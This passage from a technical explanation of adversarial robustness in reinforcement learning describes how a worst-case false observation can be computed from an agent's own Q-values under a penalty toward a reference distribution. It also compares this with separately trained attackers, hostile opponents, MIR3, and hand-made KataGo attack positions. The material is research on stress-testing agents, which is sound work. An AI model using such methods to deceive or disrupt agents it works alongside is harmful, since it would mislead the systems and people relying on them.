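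Nakanishi and colleagues remove the need to train a separate attacker. The attacker gains exactly what the agent loses, so its estimate of future return is the agent's estimate with the sign reversed. The agent already learns $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the attacker shows it a false observation $\tilde s$, the agent picks its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)$, and the expected return is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over actions drawn from that policy. The most harmful false observation is the one that gives the lowest average, and finding it takes no additional steps in the environment.

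They also replace the hard limit on the attacker with a penalty for straying from a reference distribution $p$, such as one that makes every small change equally likely. With a common form of the penalty, and leaving out a term that keeps the agent's actions random, the attacker shows $\tilde s$ with probability proportional to

$$p(\tilde s\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,Q(s,a)\Big),$$

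where $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. This is the same kind of formula that Reddi and colleagues use for their clumsy attacker, with $\kappa$ as the temperature.

The method also lets the agent learn from old experience, because it recalculates the attack from the agent's latest estimates. A separately trained attacker needs fresh games, since games against an earlier version of the agent no longer show how the current one reacts.

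This shortcut works because a false observation affects the world only through the agent's action, and the agent can learn the effects of each of its actions from ordinary experience. But a hostile opponent or teammate changes the next state directly through its own actions, including some that ordinary players never take. The victim's $Q$ would have to cover those actions as well, and some agent has to take them before $Q$ can learn their effects.

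MIR3 avoids this problem by using no attacker, though the weight of its penalty needs careful tuning. KataGo's hand-made positions also take very little compute, but people have to find each new kind of attack and write down positions that lead to it.
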